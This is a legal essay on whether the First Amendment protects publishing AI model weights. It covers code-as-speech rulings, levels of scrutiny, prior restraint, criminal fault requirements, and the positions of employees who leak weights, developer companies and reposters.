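In the 1990s, the government treated posting encryption software online as an export that needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour. It found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It gave no opinion on object code, the translated version that computers run. The court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding, though other judges still cite it.

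The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a suit by a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Under this holding, a court considers what the code does only when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules he challenged were valid.

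A more recent ruling, issued by the Third Circuit in February 2026, is less favourable to publishers. It concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to distribute files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The law exempts files sent to licensed manufacturers or to people outside the state. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the court rejected that argument and held that the First Amendment can cover code only if the person claiming its protection shows that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

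Under this test, a judge considers whether people can read the code, how they use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The court did not decide whether gun files pass the test. The company had not explained how its files worked and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the ruling conflicts with *Junger* because the lower court considered a file's function before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, and the state filed one on November 25 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). At the start of December, the justices had not announced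 whether they would take the case.

The answers to most of the Third Circuit's questions would count against First Amendment protection for weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made much the same argument two years earlier in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), which compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert would learn nothing from reading the weights, which are just a list of numbers. People distribute weights so that machines can run them, which makes weights more like object code than like an equation in a journal.

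He answers *Junger* with an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning every object would be speech about itself.

Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect even when nobody can read it. He replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers study the weights themselves. Two scientists who exchange a file to work out how a model stores a fact are using it to communicate about their research. The Third Circuit's test depends on the particular use, so these scientists might have a First Amendment claim that would be unavailable to a company posting the same file for everyone.

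The best argument on the other side is based on what models produce. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Americans' established right to receive ideas from any source and publishers' established right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently applied to social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). He argues that an AI company exercises the same kind of control when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its safeguards. Paradis (2024) also builds on *Moody* and would apply the most demanding constitutional test to laws aimed at language models. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the old slogan "code is speech" will not be enough, but that the technology being a *language* model should count for a lot.

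Other scholars dispute the premise that a model's output is speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. The law professor Peter Salib also thinks the output is not speech, but he would give it the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

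Even if Barthold is right about output, his argument supports a right to publish weights only indirectly. A company that has to keep its weights secret can still choose the model's training data and values, and the public can still read the model's answers through a website. Rozenshtein similarly accepts that people may have a right to use models, as they have a right to play video games, but points out that most already use them without having the weights. The argument for a right to publish weights is stronger for a user who can't send confidential files to a company's servers, or who relies on a model that the company then withdraws.

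Mark and Scher take the middle position that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but probably does protect training algorithms and the text that people write with a model's help. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect, but the court left that question open. In 2001 the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer sends it to another. Mark and Scher still advise legislators to assume a high level of protection, which is good advice because the law is unsettled.

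### Content or function

Even if the First Amendment covers weights, the government can restrict them with a strong enough reason. How strong the reason must be depends on whether the restriction concerns what the weights express or what they do.

| How a court views the rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It does not restrict speech | A rational connection to a legitimate purpose |
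| It restricts speech for reasons unrelated to the message (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest, and a rule not substantially broader than necessary |
| It restricts speech because of its subject or message (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |

Code cases have usually fallen in the middle row. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's ability to decrypt a disc, not what programmers might learn from reading it. Mark and Scher also cite an engineer whom prosecutors charged with illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal judge refused to dismiss the charge.

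*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by a group of scholars, used this reasoning to defend California's SB 1047. It argued that the bill restricted the release of weights because of dangerous capabilities, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. It compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning an effigy. It also described versions that would fail, such as a rule under which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

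A compute threshold is the easiest rule to defend as neutral, since it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. But compute is a crude measure of danger, so a developer could argue that a ban on publishing the weights of every model above the threshold is broader than necessary. A rule based on whether a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon fits the danger better, but it looks more like a rule about content. If legislators narrow the offence in this way to protect research, courts may therefore review the law more strictly.

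Mark and Scher think a capability test could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on helping foreign terrorist groups, even through training in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. But the Court stressed that the law applied only to people who worked with a group they knew to be a terrorist organization. Someone who posts weights publicly is not working with anyone in particular. *Holder* therefore helps the government show that its interest is compelling but has little bearing on a ban on general publication.

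In January 2025, the Court deferred to Congress on national security in a case closer to commercial technology, upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. A developer could answer that no other supplier offered an equivalent to TikTok, but users can often download an open foreign model about as capable as the one the government wants to ban. If they can, the ban would do little for national security, and a court might find it too broad.

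### Bans before publication and punishment afterwards

Courts are more suspicious of orders not to publish than of punishment after publication. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White agreed that the newspapers could publish, but warned that prosecutors might be able to charge them afterwards under the espionage laws. An order not to publish keeps the material from the public before a jury can decide whether publishing it is a crime.

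Courts are more reluctant to block publication in advance than to punish it afterward, but the release of weights is permanent, so blocking it in advance does the most good. The injunction against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which a judge found the danger great enough to justify doing so. A judge might reach the same conclusion about weights if government tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but probably not if the evidence were a forecast about future systems.

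A permit requirement is a different kind of prior restraint, because an official decides each case under general rules. Mark and Scher call limits on open release an "administrative prior restraint". They say such a scheme must have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and must put the burden on the government to justify a refusal. A scheme that is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need all of these safeguards. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein because the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for adequate review by a judge.

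The proposals in Congress differ widely on these points. The 2024 Senate bill would probably fail if the safeguards applied, because its review takes months and it states no route to court. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because it sets short deadlines, requires evidence and lets the developer go to court. Anthropic's draft would be safer still, because officials would have to persuade a judge first. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic followed no published standard. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

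The form of the restraint also affects what a defendant can argue at trial. Two Supreme Court cases arose from a 1963 civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, whose leaders had no permit and defied a judge's order. The Court upheld their contempt convictions in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) because they should have challenged the order in court before disobeying it. Two years later, it overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit because the permit law gave officials too much discretion.

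A company charged with publishing weights without a permit could argue in its defense that the permit law violates the First Amendment. If it had instead defied a court injunction against publishing, it generally could not make that argument at its contempt trial, even if the injunction was wrong.

### What changes when the penalty is prison

Most free-speech rules apply to fines and damages as well as to prison, so a legislature can't avoid the First Amendment by choosing a fine. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, although the maximum penalty was a civil fine of $1,000. The threat of prison mainly affects how clear the law must be and how much fault prosecutors must prove.

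A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to choose their targets. The Supreme Court said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates less vagueness when the penalty is criminal, and even less when the law threatens free speech. The doctrine can also protect people from large civil penalties. In 2012, the Court set aside fines of about $1.24 million against ABC television stations over a scene of brief nudity, because the regulator had not given fair notice that such a scene was indecent.

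Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was vague because a file that "may be used" to print a gun by one programmer may be useless to another. Krause rejected the argument because the law depends on a fact about the file, and if that fact is hard to establish in a particular case, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the defendant. By the same reasoning, "trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" is probably clear enough, as long as the statute explains how to count fine-tuning and merging. "Poses an unreasonable risk" would be much harder to defend as the definition of a crime, unless it applied only after an official had told the developer that its model met the standard.

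The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state could not jail a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proving that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise sell only books they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court required proof of at least recklessness in prosecutions for threats, also to avoid deterring lawful speech. If courts treated weights as speech, a strict-liability offence of publishing them would almost certainly be invalid.

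A fault requirement can also protect a defendant whose First Amendment challenge fails. In 2002, a federal judge allowed the criminal prosecution of ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sold a program for removing copy protection from electronic books. The judge held that the law was valid because it targeted what the program did. A jury then acquitted the company, after its managers testified that they had not meant to break the law.

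Congress wrote an unusually careful fault element into 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), a 1999 law on bomb-making instructions that carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Teaching people how to make them, or distributing information about it, is a crime in two situations:

- the person intends that someone will use the information for a federal crime of violence;
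- the person gives it to someone, knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

Jarrett Smith, an Army private, explained bomb-making to an undercover FBI agent who claimed to be planning an attack. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2020, although a chemistry teacher who gives the same explanation to a class commits no offence.

The constitutionally safest weights offence would copy the fault element of § 842(p), which requires either a purpose of assisting a crime or knowledge that a particular recipient plans to commit one. It would cover someone who gave a model to a friend while knowing that the friend planned to poison a water supply. But it would not cover the releases that worry advocates most, such as those by a company that wants to win customers or an engineer who thinks AI should belong to everybody. Both may realize that some stranger will probably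 misuse the file, but neither intends an attack or knows of a particular recipient's plans. An offence that reached them would have to punish knowing publication of a forbidden model, whatever the publisher's purpose. It would therefore depend much more on a court accepting that weights are not speech, or that the rule targets only their function.

### The employee, the company and the reposter

An employee who leaks weights has the weakest free-speech claim. He promised to keep them secret, and the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that a general law enforcing promises can apply even to a newspaper that publishes true information. Laws against theft are also general, and they apply even if the thief had a political motive.

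The employee might say that posting the file was itself a protest against secrecy. Rozenshtein accepts that distributing weights could occasionally express a message, but he thinks the government would usually still win. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had a substantial reason, unrelated to his message, for wanting people to keep their cards. The employee would have a much stronger claim if he published an internal memo showing that his employer had hidden a failed safety test, because people can read a memo and this one would concern a matter of public importance.

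A company that publishes its own model has a better claim because it has broken no promise and stolen nothing. Its claim would be strongest against a law that let officials delay every model above a compute threshold for months without finding any of them dangerous. The company could bring evidence from scientists who study its weights, which is the kind of detail that Defense Distributed left out. The claim would be weakest if the company were prosecuted for knowingly defying an order against one model, after a hearing at which experts showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company could also still communicate by publishing its research and source code and offering the model through a supervised service.

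The reposter's position depends partly on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. The negotiators sued for damages under the wiretapping laws. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the people who passed on and broadcast the tape had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a matter of public interest. The Court expressly left open whether the same rule would apply to trade secrets.

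A stranger who reposts leaked weights could argue that, like Vopper in *Bartnicki*, he merely passed on what someone else had stolen. The government could answer, relying on Krause, that Vopper was delivering words for people to hear, much like a pamphlet, whereas weights are mainly for a machine to run. Either way, *Bartnicki* would not protect a reposter who had asked for the leak or helped to arrange it.

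A California dispute over the same DVD program as in *Corley* comes closer to the reposter's situation. Andrew Bunner had found the program online and copied it to his own website. In 2003, the state's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a judge from ordering him to take the program down, if it was still a trade secret and he had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly. The following year, a lower appeals court cancelled the order because so many people had copied the program by the time the case began that it was probably no longer secret. Timing would therefore matter to a reposter's free-speech claim as well as to his liability under trade-secret law, since a prosecutor would struggle to explain what public danger one more copy had added a month after a leak.
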